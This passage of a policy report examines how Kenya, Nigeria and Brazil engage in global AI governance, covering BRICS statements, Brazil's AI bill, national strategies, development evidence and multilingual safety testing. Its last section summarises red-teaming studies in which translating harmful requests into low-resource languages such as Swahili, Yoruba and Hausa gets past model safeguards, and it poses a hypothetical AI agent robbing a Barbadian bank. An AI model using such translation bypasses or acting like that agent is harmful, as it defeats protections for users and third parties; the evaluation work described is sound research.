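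Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the main passage on AI, in which the leaders "further note" that cooperation on access to AI, safety and reducing potential risks would be essential for a fair future, especially for the Global South. This wording does not commit them to anything. The more concrete items Mint reported were a proposed repository of digital public infrastructure (shared systems for services such as payments and identity) and a feasibility study for a communications network linking the members.

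South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went further at the New Delhi meeting, proposing that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to an opinion article in ITWeb (2026). Brazil and India, which are outside the institutes' network, could use it to develop their own tests. But China, a BRICS member, has frontier companies of its own, and unless it accepted independent tests of their models, the mechanism would mainly examine American ones.

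The leaders also highlighted China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. If other BRICS members give their time and money to Beijing's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, BRICS could draw attention away from the UN forum that Brazil wanted it to support.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has no general AI law yet. On 10 December 2024, the Senate approved a bill, PL 2338/2023, that Rodrigo Pacheco had introduced when he was president of the Senate. According to Gazeta's *Senado aprova regras para uso da inteligência artificial*, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. It would ban some outright, including systems that facilitate the sexual abuse of children and public systems that unfairly rank people by their social behaviour. High-risk uses would include hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, criminal investigation and the control of water and electricity networks.

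To get the votes, the senators removed a clause that would have classified as high-risk the systems large platforms use to recommend and distribute content. TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta* adds that people would have a right to an explanation of automated decisions and that a public authority would enforce the rules.

The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since March 2025. The dates below come from TNOnline; the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025); Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026); and *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) by The Rio Times, which checked the Chamber's own record.

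| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 March 2025 | The Chamber recorded receipt of the bill |
| April 2025 | Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created a special committee |
| 20 May 2025 | Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur, the deputy who drafts the committee's opinion |
| 28 May 2026 | Motta said he wanted a vote in 2026 and expected the opinion on 9 June |
| 9 June 2026 | Motta postponed the vote until the Chamber and the Senate reached an agreement |
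| 5 November 2026 | Ribeiro had still filed no opinion, and there was no date for a vote |

A vote in the Chamber would probably not end the process, because TNOnline expected the committee to change the Senate's text, and any change sends the bill back to the Senate. Under the Senate's version, most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even a law published in January 2027 would mostly apply from January 2029. The copyright rules would start sooner. On publication of the law, developers would have to release a summary of the protected works they had used, and the duty to pay rights holders would begin after 180 days.

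The delay weakens Brazil's bargaining position abroad. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026), Brazil ranks second or third in the world in use of ChatGPT, depending on the measure. Rules on access to this market could influence what companies do elsewhere, as EU rules have, but only once they are in force.

### What the October election changed

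In July 2026, Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that Brazil's Congress had postponed the vote on the AI bill until after the elections, while companies still faced strict and immediate demands from the electoral court for the campaign. Brazil therefore had enforceable rules for the election before it had a general law. Lima (2026) reported in *Barroso vê 'boa-fé' para regular IA apesar de divergências* that the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais in November for disobeying its decisions during the campaign.

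Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.78% of the valid votes to Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.22%, according to Xinhua's *Lula re-elected Brazilian president in runoff* (2026). Bolsonaro called the result inexplicable and said he would try to have it annulled. Lula's new term begins on 5 January 2027, and Brazil's foreign policy will probably change little. KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026) describes BRICS as Lula's way to raise the political influence of the Global South, while Bolsonaro had campaigned for closer ties with President Trump, whose government rejects binding global oversight of AI. A Bolsonaro victory might well have ended Brazil's efforts to place AI under the UN.

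The election result settled less for the AI bill. Lula acknowledged in his victory speech that he would have to work with a Congress he had not chosen, according to Okezone's *Kembali Menang di Pilpres Brasil, Lula da Silva* (2026). On 11 November Luís Roberto Barroso, a former president of the Supreme Court, said he saw good faith on both sides about regulating AI, despite the differences between Lula and the opposition. At the same event Ribeiro called regulation the country's great challenge. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports that he wanted rules that lawmakers could update often, because ordinary legislation cannot keep up. He also cited company leaders' own fears of losing control of AI.

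The Chamber has since approved a separate government bill on competition in digital markets, by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026). The bill would let Brazil's competition authority impose special duties on companies that have at least 50 billion reais in worldwide revenue and 5 billion in Brazil and meet other criteria. It covers cloud computing and search, among other services, so it could apply to some companies that also build frontier models. It now goes to the Senate. The bill contains no safety tests for AI, and its approval does not mean that deputies agree on PL 2338.

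### Three strategies?

Brazil's strategy can be described reasonably well as building blocs around the UN. The records also suggest that Kenya's strategy is to join the safety institutions and that Nigeria's is to sign international statements while stressing growth, but these descriptions fit less well.

Kenya's label is accurate, given its place in the institutes' network, but too narrow. In one week of September 2026, Kenya also co-chaired a bloc of middle powers, argued for a central UN role and signed an agreement with a frontier company. Its strategy seems to be to join everything available and find out later which forum is useful. Ruto also stresses growth, and said in New York that Kenya wanted AI to raise farm productivity, improve health care and create jobs.

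The description of Nigeria as focused on growth does not fit its record of signatures. Nigeria signed the Seoul text, which was the most specific about dangerous models, but not the New Delhi declaration, which dealt most with growth and did not address frontier risk. Kenya and Brazil also present AI as a route to development, and Nigeria differs from them in having started fewer initiatives of its own. That judgement could be unfair if Nigerian officials have done much of their work inside the African Union, where it is harder to see.

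Brazil has used its G20 and BRICS presidencies to get other governments to endorse a UN role, and the BRICS statement remained in place after India took over as host. Most of the countries that Brazil wants included in the talks belong to neither group, but asking small groups to support a universal forum is a reasonable tactic.

| | Kenya | Nigeria | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
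| Seoul ministers' text, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Institutes' network | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Expert panel of the AI Safety Report | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| G20 | Through the African Union | Through the African Union | Member, chair in 2024 |
| BRICS | Neither member nor partner | Partner | Member, host in 2025 |
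| Who leads | Special Envoy and foreign ministry | Technology ministry | President and foreign ministry |
| Main initiatives | Middle Powers meeting, planned safety declaration, Anthropic declaration | Backing for Current AI | G20 text on AI, BRICS statement on AI |

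## How do governments present AI as a chance for development?

The governments of Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil pursue AI diplomacy in different forums, but they make much the same case for AI at home. They argue that their countries have too few teachers, doctors, farm advisers and administrators, that AI can do part of their work, and that countries that adopt it late will fall further behind.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) makes the fullest version of this case. Training a doctor takes years, and building a profession can take generations. The Bank's economists think AI can shorten that time. It can take over the hardest parts of a job so that people with less training can do the rest, or let a nurse screen medical images that once needed a specialist. It can also save time for those already trained, such as teachers planning lessons.

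The fear of falling behind comes from history. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. AI is spreading much faster, and middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic six months after its launch. But in April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income ones. The World Bank's announcement, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), quotes its chief economist, Indermit Gill, as saying that AI had thrown developing economies "a lifeline" but that they must hurry.

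Job losses are a smaller concern in this argument than they are in rich countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and make another 16.2% more productive, compared with 14.2% and 18.7% in high-income countries. So in developing countries AI could make more than three jobs more productive for each one it automates, though the jobs at risk include many of the better ones. Call centres and back offices have helped India and the Philippines grow, and one large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025.

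Governments use the development argument to support three aims: growth and better public services, technological independence, and a fair return for the minerals, data and labour their countries supply. Most national plans combine at least two.

### Growth and public services

In the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), launched in Nairobi on 27 March 2025, the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy aims to make Kenya Africa's leading hub for creating AI models. It wants to build up infrastructure, data and research, and to spread the use of AI in farming, health care, education, security and public services. It also expects AI to raise GDP and cut the cost of government.

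Kenya's national AI strategy has a reported cost of 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, over five years. Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, called this sum a budget, while Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, wrote that the strategy required it. Njaaga's description is probably better, since the ministry hopes to raise money from public and private investors. As of February 2026, Kenya had not set a timeline for the task force and other bodies meant to supervise the work (International Science Council, 2026).

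Nigeria's technology ministry published a draft national strategy in August 2024. The strategy aims to make the country a global leader in using AI for sustainable development, starting with foundations such as computing power and skilled people. A separate government programme aims to train three million Nigerians in technical skills. Nalwoga describes Nigeria's focus as inclusive growth, with a push for control over its own data.

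In July 2024, President Lula's government in Brazil presented a plan called "AI for the Good of All", with a budget of 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028. About 60% of the money is for innovation in business and a quarter is for infrastructure, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five most powerful. Public services get 1.8 billion reais. Support for regulation and governance gets about 100 million reais, less than 0.5% of the total, although Brazil argues for AI governance at the UN, the G20 and BRICS.

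The African Union subtitled its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". According to Capital FM, only six African countries had their own national strategy at that point: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. It reports that the frameworks African governments have been writing since then focus largely on growth, investment and competitiveness.

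In April 2025, African governments adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda. They called for a fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic money, with a target of $60 billion, though no one had pledged that sum. The target was 20 times the amount UN Secretary-General António Guterres later sought for developing countries worldwide.

| Plan | Main ambition | Money or target |
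|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2025–2030 | Africa's leading hub for AI models | 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), from public and private sources |
| Nigeria, draft of 2024 | Global leadership in AI for sustainable development | Three million people trained, through a separate programme |
| Brazil, 2024–2028 | AI "for the good of all", with strong national infrastructure | 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) |
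| African Union, 2025–2030 | A common African approach centred on development | Mid-term review in 2027 |
| Africa Declaration, 2025 | African leadership in trustworthy AI | A $60 billion fund, as a target |
| Egypt, 2025–2030 | A larger technology sector and more specialists | 7.7% of GDP from information and communications technology, 30,000 AI specialists |

By June 2026 more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy, but Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries to have done so, according to the World Bank. South Africa, which has far more AI researchers than most of its neighbours, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

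### Technological independence

The Kenyan ministry also wants Kenyans to produce AI as well as consume it. During its consultations, which included town hall meetings in the counties, people raised fears of "data colonialism", in which foreign companies take personal data and give little back. The ministry presents local development partly as protection against systems built elsewhere that do not suit Kenya. It reports in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched* that the minister, William Kabogo, promised at the launch that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny".

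There is good evidence that imported AI systems can work poorly in developing countries. The World Bank describes a medical tool that recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it was trained on data from rich countries. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on Vietnamese data. According to a 2025 study cited by Capital FM, AI models support only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

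But these problems call for adapting existing models. Someone can download an open model, train it further on local records and run it on modest equipment. Building a frontier model costs far more. The World Bank expects five American companies to spend $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital in 2026, while Brazil's plan comes to around $1 billion a year. The Bank's economists doubt that full "AI sovereignty" would work even for a government that could pay for it. A national data centre still needs foreign chips, and if many countries each build their own system, none of them gets the low costs that come with a worldwide market. The economists recommend combining open models with computing power shared between neighbouring countries.

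Their recommendation depends on companies continuing to release good open models, but the same economists found that the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020. If that continues, countries that planned to adapt open models may have to pay for closed ones. That risk strengthens the case for a few regional models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America or SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

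The rich Gulf states see AI as a way to earn money after oil, and they are trying to own part of its supply. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic models. In the United Arab Emirates, home of the Falcon models, the company G42 is working with OpenAI and other American firms on a large computing site in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates has also offered $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, which makes it a donor and a potential supplier there.

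Egypt, a lower-middle-income country, has no comparable wealth to invest. The second edition of its national strategy, published in January 2025, is mainly about people and firms. By 2030 the government wants 30,000 AI specialists, more than 250 AI companies and a technology sector that produces 7.7% of GDP. Egypt hopes to earn more from skilled work on AI that others largely build, so its plan is closer to Kenya's than to Saudi Arabia's.

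### A fair return for minerals, data and labour

The fair-return argument is that developing countries should get a larger share of the proceeds from AI because their people mine some of the minerals in the hardware, produce some of the data and do some of the labelling. Ruto made this case in New York in September 2026, and the civil society coalitions that objected to "AI extractivism" had made it more sharply in July. Charlette N'Guessan, who works on data for the African company Amini, told Capital FM that "data is infrastructure, and the continent is mostly a source of it".

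Mining often damages the environment of people who receive little of the proceeds. Lehuedé gives the example of lithium, a metal used in the batteries of phones and other devices. Indigenous communities near extraction sites in South America have seen flamingo colonies and tree species decline as lithium extraction uses scarce water.

Kenya's data labellers are the best-documented case on labour. Some of the texts they have to read are violent or sexual, so that chatbots can be trained to refuse to produce such material. The World Bank reports that some labellers earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour in 2023, when the statutory minimum wage was about $1.20. Their pay was therefore legal, at up to two-thirds above the minimum. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this rate also covered its premises, managers and quality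 checks. Workers told the magazine that the texts, some of which described the sexual abuse of children, had left them with lasting distress.

The gap between $12.50 and $2 shows that the people doing the hardest part of the work got a small share of the contract price, though it does not by itself show how much Sama or OpenAI gained. The workers were also exposed to harm that a comparison of hourly wages leaves out. A country could set rules on counselling, contracts and exposure limits, but if Kenya alone raised the cost, companies could move the work elsewhere, which is a reason to agree on minimum standards with other governments.

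Developing countries can earn a good deal from the AI supply chain by manufacturing. According to the World Bank, they account for about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. The five largest exporters among them, none of them African, are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. All five manufacture electronics, and some also mine minerals.

The three aims can also conflict. A ministry that wants growth will try to attract Google or Microsoft quickly, perhaps with tax breaks. One that wants a fair return will ask these companies to pay more, and one that wants independence hopes to replace them eventually. Kenya is attempting all three, and its joint declaration with Anthropic mainly covers growth.

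### Where the trillion dollars comes from

The African Development Bank's *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025) projects that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, a figure that Nalwoga, among others, repeats. The consultancy Bazara Tech carried out the study under a G20 working group on digital transformation, according to the bank's press release, *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025).

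The calculation is short. According to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025), the consultants expect AI to add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and assign Africa 4% of it:

$25 trillion × 4% = $1 trillion

They describe 4% as a fair share, but Africa now produces just under 3% of global output, so 4% assumes that a continent with weak infrastructure gains more from AI, relative to its size, than the rest of the world does. A share in line with its present output would be at most $750 billion. In the consultants' scenario in which current trends continue, Africa gets about 1%, or $250 billion. The 4% figure is their best case, in which data, computing power, skills, trust and capital all improve together across most of the continent. They warn that the gain shrinks if only eight or ten countries get ready.

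The press release also divides the gain among sectors, with 20% for agriculture, 14% for wholesale and retail trade, 9% for manufacturing, 8% for finance and 7% for health. These look like shares of the trillion, not separate estimates that add up to it, so they are little evidence for the total.

Without AI, the consultants expect Africa's GDP to reach $4.23 trillion in 2035, measured in 2015 dollars. With it, they expect $5.23 trillion, which is 24% more. Over ten years, that gain would require AI to add about 2.1 percentage points to growth every year. The World Bank cites a much smaller effect. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries by 0.8 points, from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. Ten years of that would make an economy about 8% larger. For Africa, this would be roughly $340 billion, about a third of the $1 trillion gain the consultants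 expect.

The comparison is rough, because the World Bank's scenario covers all developing countries and a different decade. Africa could do better than the average if it is starting from further behind, or worse because fewer people there are online. AI has also improved quickly since economists made these estimates. Still, the $1 trillion figure is a share that the consultants chose, applied to a forecast of the global total, so it makes more sense as a target than as a number for finance ministers to plan on. The consultants set the first deadlines for the end of this month, December 2026. By then, they wanted donors and development banks to have secured the first $4 billion of an African AI fund, and the African Union to have begun building two regional centres for AI chips.

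In the World Bank's optimistic scenario, rich countries gain more from AI than developing countries do, with their potential growth rising from 1.2% to 3.6% a year. The Bank's economists attribute about two-thirds of the expected gap in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies. AI could therefore raise incomes in developing countries and still leave them further behind, which complicates the claim that adopting it is the way to catch up.

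### What trials have measured

One of the strongest pieces of evidence from a low-income country is a trial of an AI tutor that ran in Sierra Leone from October to December 2025. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which Google and its partner Fab AI carried out with 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. They randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes either to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for half of the weekly teaching time. Guided Learning asks students questions and gives hints instead of simply supplying answers. Students worked in pairs on a tablet or computer for about 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, and teachers planned and led each lesson. All the teachers had the same training.

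A separate company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests, which students took without AI. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries. That sounds like a lot for eight weeks, partly because students in these countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year on these figures. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 (almost no effect) to 0.49.

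Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation a student started above average. If that pattern holds across the whole range, a student one standard deviation above average gained around 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker students back, and they do not expect better AI models to solve this without changes in teaching.

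Conditions in the trial were also better than a typical rural school could offer. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems throughout. According to the World Bank, 32% of schools in rural sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity and 68% lack consistent internet access. To provide the same conditions, a government would have to pay for tablets, power, internet connections and support staff as well as the AI.

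Good teaching seems to matter as much as the software. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, includes one in which guided use of AI raised scores on an unassisted test by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect. This casts doubt on the idea that AI can simply replace scarce teachers. In Sierra Leone, AI made teachers more effective, and the researchers credit the teachers with much of the result.

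Cheaper tools may suit poor schools better. In Ghana, students used a mathematics tutor called Rori by text message on basic phones, in two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. They gained nearly a year's learning at a cost of about $5 each, according to the World Bank. The Bank also describes a WhatsApp assistant that advised Kenyan small businesses on stock, customers and marketing. Only businesses that were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. The students in Sierra Leone showed the same pattern, which suggests that AI could widen gaps within a country even while the average improves.

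The evidence on other scarce professions is thinner. AI imaging in Bangladesh let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but this does not show how many people kept their sight. The Bank's team reviewed articles on AI in health care and found that only 0.2% measured effects on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog.

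When researchers in Bangladesh used AI and mobile phone records to identify poor households for cash payments, the results were less accurate than those of existing methods. The Bank's economists, who are enthusiastic about AI, acknowledge that definitive evidence of faster growth, better jobs or better services at scale is hard to find. The trials support the claim that AI can help particular workers and students under good conditions, but not yet the claim that it will transform an economy.

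### Does the development message mainly help companies?

Critics argue that this message presents a company's search for customers as a public good, and they have some evidence. Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone, its charitable arm helped pay for the trial, and the company then presented the average gain in *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* on its Africa blog. The African Development Bank told G20 governments that supporting AI in Africa "expands global markets". The World Bank thanks Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic for their input, along with many ministries and universities. China has a similar interest. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that China courted the Global South at its AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over AI rules.

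Presenting AI as a chance for development can also weaken the case for regulation. At the same conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries must first be able to seize the opportunity. The World Bank advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and to add AI rules later where those fall short. It reasons that poor countries have few regulators, but the advice also suits companies that want fewer obligations.

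Supporters can fairly reply that a product can be useful even if its seller has an interest in promoting it. An outside company scored the tests in Sierra Leone, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and reported the unequal results, which a sales department might have left out. Governments have their own reasons to want AI. They put capacity building first in the UN's consultations, and a ministry with too few doctors has good reason to want a diagnostic tool. Open models also let it avoid the largest sellers, at least for now.

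The objection applies most strongly to the call for speed. Gill urges governments to act quickly, but the report he was launching describes officials who lack reliable information on which tools work, and some who buy systems that prove ineffective. Waiting also harms children who lack a good mathematics teacher now. But the classroom part of the Sierra Leone trial took only nine weeks, so an education ministry could test competing products, using its own examiners, before signing a national contract. Such a short trial would not show whether the gains last or whether students come to depend on the tool.

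## Why would their presence matter for frontier AI rules?

Most developing countries don't expect to build frontier models, so the case for including them has to rest on something else. In her 2023 essay, Adan gave both sides. She allowed that governments have three reasons to prefer small forums. Fewer parties agree sooner, most of the danger comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, and rules made by a few often spread to the rest. Against these she set five reasons for wider talks:

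- AI capabilities spread, so any set of rules will eventually need many countries.
- Governments that join early are more likely to stay committed.
- Governments left out may turn to rival groups.
- Developing countries have expertise that the others lack.
- It is wrong to make decisions that deeply affect most of the world without consulting it.

UN officials have since put more weight on the idea that harm from AI crosses borders and does the most damage where defences are weak. Only the last of Adan's reasons would still hold if wider participation did not improve the rules.

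### Exposure: an AI agent breaks into a bank

A model built in California can cause damage anywhere with an internet connection. HeadTopics reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, made this point before the Bridgetown summit. He cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The UN's Scientific Panel concluded that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to misuse of AI because it has little capacity to limit the harm, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

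This evidence covers defences but not losses, and thieves have more to steal in rich countries. It is reasonable to infer that weakly defended states suffer most, but nobody has shown this with figures for damage.

The best-known illustration is Prime Minister Mia Mottley's hypothetical example, from the Bridgetown summit, of an AI agent that hacks a bank in Barbados. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it came up as a question, and that she agreed the company should pay and her government should have a "kill switch" for its models. Earlier that month, Barbadian regulators had found no measurable evidence that AI poses a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring (Joseph, 2026, *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*). Rwanda would face the same questions with far less money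 than Barbados.

Suppose a thief abroad uses an AI agent, running on an American company's model, to steal money from a Barbadian bank. The bank bears the loss at first. The thief may be impossible to find, so the bank might sue the firm that sold the agent or the company that built the model. A Barbadian court could order the model's developer to pay, but if the developer had no assets in Barbados, it could ignore the order unless an American court enforced it. The bank would also need to show that the developer had breached some duty, and no international rule defines what developers owe to third parties abroad.

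Rich countries have not settled even an easier version of the problem. Nobody has yet decided who is to blame when a customer's own AI agent loses the customer's money, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*. Some banks are changing their terms to make customers responsible. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents, and Singapore's financial regulator plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol so that banks can identify the agents they deal with.

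A victim in Barbados might also struggle to find anyone at the company to complain to. Anthony and colleagues write that multinationals tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and staff their regional offices for sales and operations. A local manager who wants to help usually has no authority over the model.

Mottley wanted the kill switch as a condition of sale, which would let Barbados stop a service it had bought. That would help if the bank's own AI assistant went wrong, but it would not stop the thief's agent, because Barbados is not the customer for that service. Only the company, or a government with power over the company, can suspend the thief's account. If the thief had downloaded an open model and was running it on a private computer, nobody would have a kill switch for it. Shutting off a purchased model would also immediately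 cut off the hospitals and tax offices that use it.

Barbados could change several details if it helped write the rules. If the drafters, thinking of American losses, told companies to report only incidents costing more than $1 billion, a theft of $500 million would escape the rule, although it would equal roughly 7% of what Barbados produces in a year. A Barbadian delegate would probably notice this and ask for a threshold adjusted for the size of each economy. The delegate might also want a rule requiring companies to suspend an account quickly when a victim's government asks, and a fund to compensate victims before courts decide who is to blame. Shipping has a similar arrangement for tanker oil spills, in which the shipowner's compulsory insurance pays first and an international fund financed by companies that receive oil covers much of the rest.

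Developing countries' exposure to harm is a stronger argument for including them in talks on compensation and notification than in talks on prevention. Officials in Washington could think of these details without them, and safeguards that stop an agent from robbing a bank in Ohio also protect a bank in Bridgetown. For prevention, exposure is therefore mainly an argument for good rules, whoever writes them. Interests conflict more over compensation and notification, because a company would rather pay less and disclose less, and its home government may take its side.

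### Knowledge: what happens in Kiswahili, Hausa and Yoruba

People who live where a model is used can notice failures that testers elsewhere miss. At an event during the New Delhi summit, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken, which can be an emergency. Some local languages describe this with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system might miss the danger, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government tried to use AI to plan road repairs. The existing tools had been trained on smooth American and European roads, but more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt roads, so researchers had to label local images and train a new model.

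*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the most official evidence, a joint multilingual test by members of the institutes' network. Singapore's institute led the work, which tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Kiswahili. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged the answers, then people who knew the languages checked them.

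Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, within about 10 to 15%. People judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 percentage points apart within a single category of harm. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored lower than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

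Kenya's institute wrote the section on Swahili. Its staff found answers that mixed Swahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Someone who asked what to do about a hacked electronic tax account received instructions for viewing their transactions. Another answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself. The judging model also made mistakes, such as labelling an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

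The testers ran the tests once in each language, with few reviewers, and both models were well behind the frontier by the time the results came out. The results are better evidence that testers need speakers of each language than of how dangerous current models are.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of more recent models. It uses about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Amharic. A model wrote local scenarios with safe and unsafe requests for each, and software translated them. Native speakers then checked the results and labelled the requests. Another model scored, from 0 to 100, how well each system handled safe and unsafe requests. The table shows some of the scores, and its last column gives the language quality of the African-language answers.

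| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 | 8.4 |

The top two models are commercial models that people use over the internet, and the other three are open models that anyone can download. The gap grows as the models get weaker. One reason for caution is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, although people checked a sample of its judgements.

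Azime and colleagues also found that a model's poor command of a language can look like caution. A weak model often gave no dangerous help because its answer was garbled or incomplete, and a simple count of refusals would record that as safe behaviour. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the same effect in six models tested in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Under rules that depend on test scores, a model might pass in Yoruba because it barely understands the language, then become more dangerous when its developer improves its Yoruba.

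An answer can also cause harm without breaking any safety policy. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment, which would be dangerous. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored 128 answers against Nigerian medical guidelines, with 2 for correct and −1 for actively harmful.

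Five small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and the raters judged none of its answers harmful. The raters disagreed about when an unintelligible answer counted as harmful, so the share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models was 38% or 25%, depending on the definition. The sample was small and some calls to the frontier model failed, but two people who scored the answers separately both found a wide gap between the small models and the frontier model.

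That result supports the knowledge argument but also provides the best objection to it. Frontier rules apply to frontier models, which are the models that do best in Hausa and Swahili. If the language gap closes as models improve, the problem may not need a diplomatic solution.

Three things weaken the objection. First, clinics and families with poor connections often can't use the best model, and a government that discusses only the frontier may overlook the models its citizens use. Second, people who want to misuse a model can choose the language, so anyone with translation software can exploit a weakness in Zulu, wherever they live. Gabriel and colleagues cite earlier research in which translating harmful requests into little-used languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then a frontier model, in most attempts. The gap has shrunk since then, but in a small test of Llama 3.1, *A Translational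 Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts across five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Third, that test took about two hours on one ordinary computer, so checking for such gaps needs little time or equipment.

Another objection is that knowledge can reach the rule makers without going through governments. Most of the AfriGuard researchers belong to Masakhane, a network of African language specialists, and they didn't need a seat at a summit. A company could hire the same people. So the evidence supports putting Hausa speakers on testing teams more strongly than it supports including Nigerian ministers in the talks.

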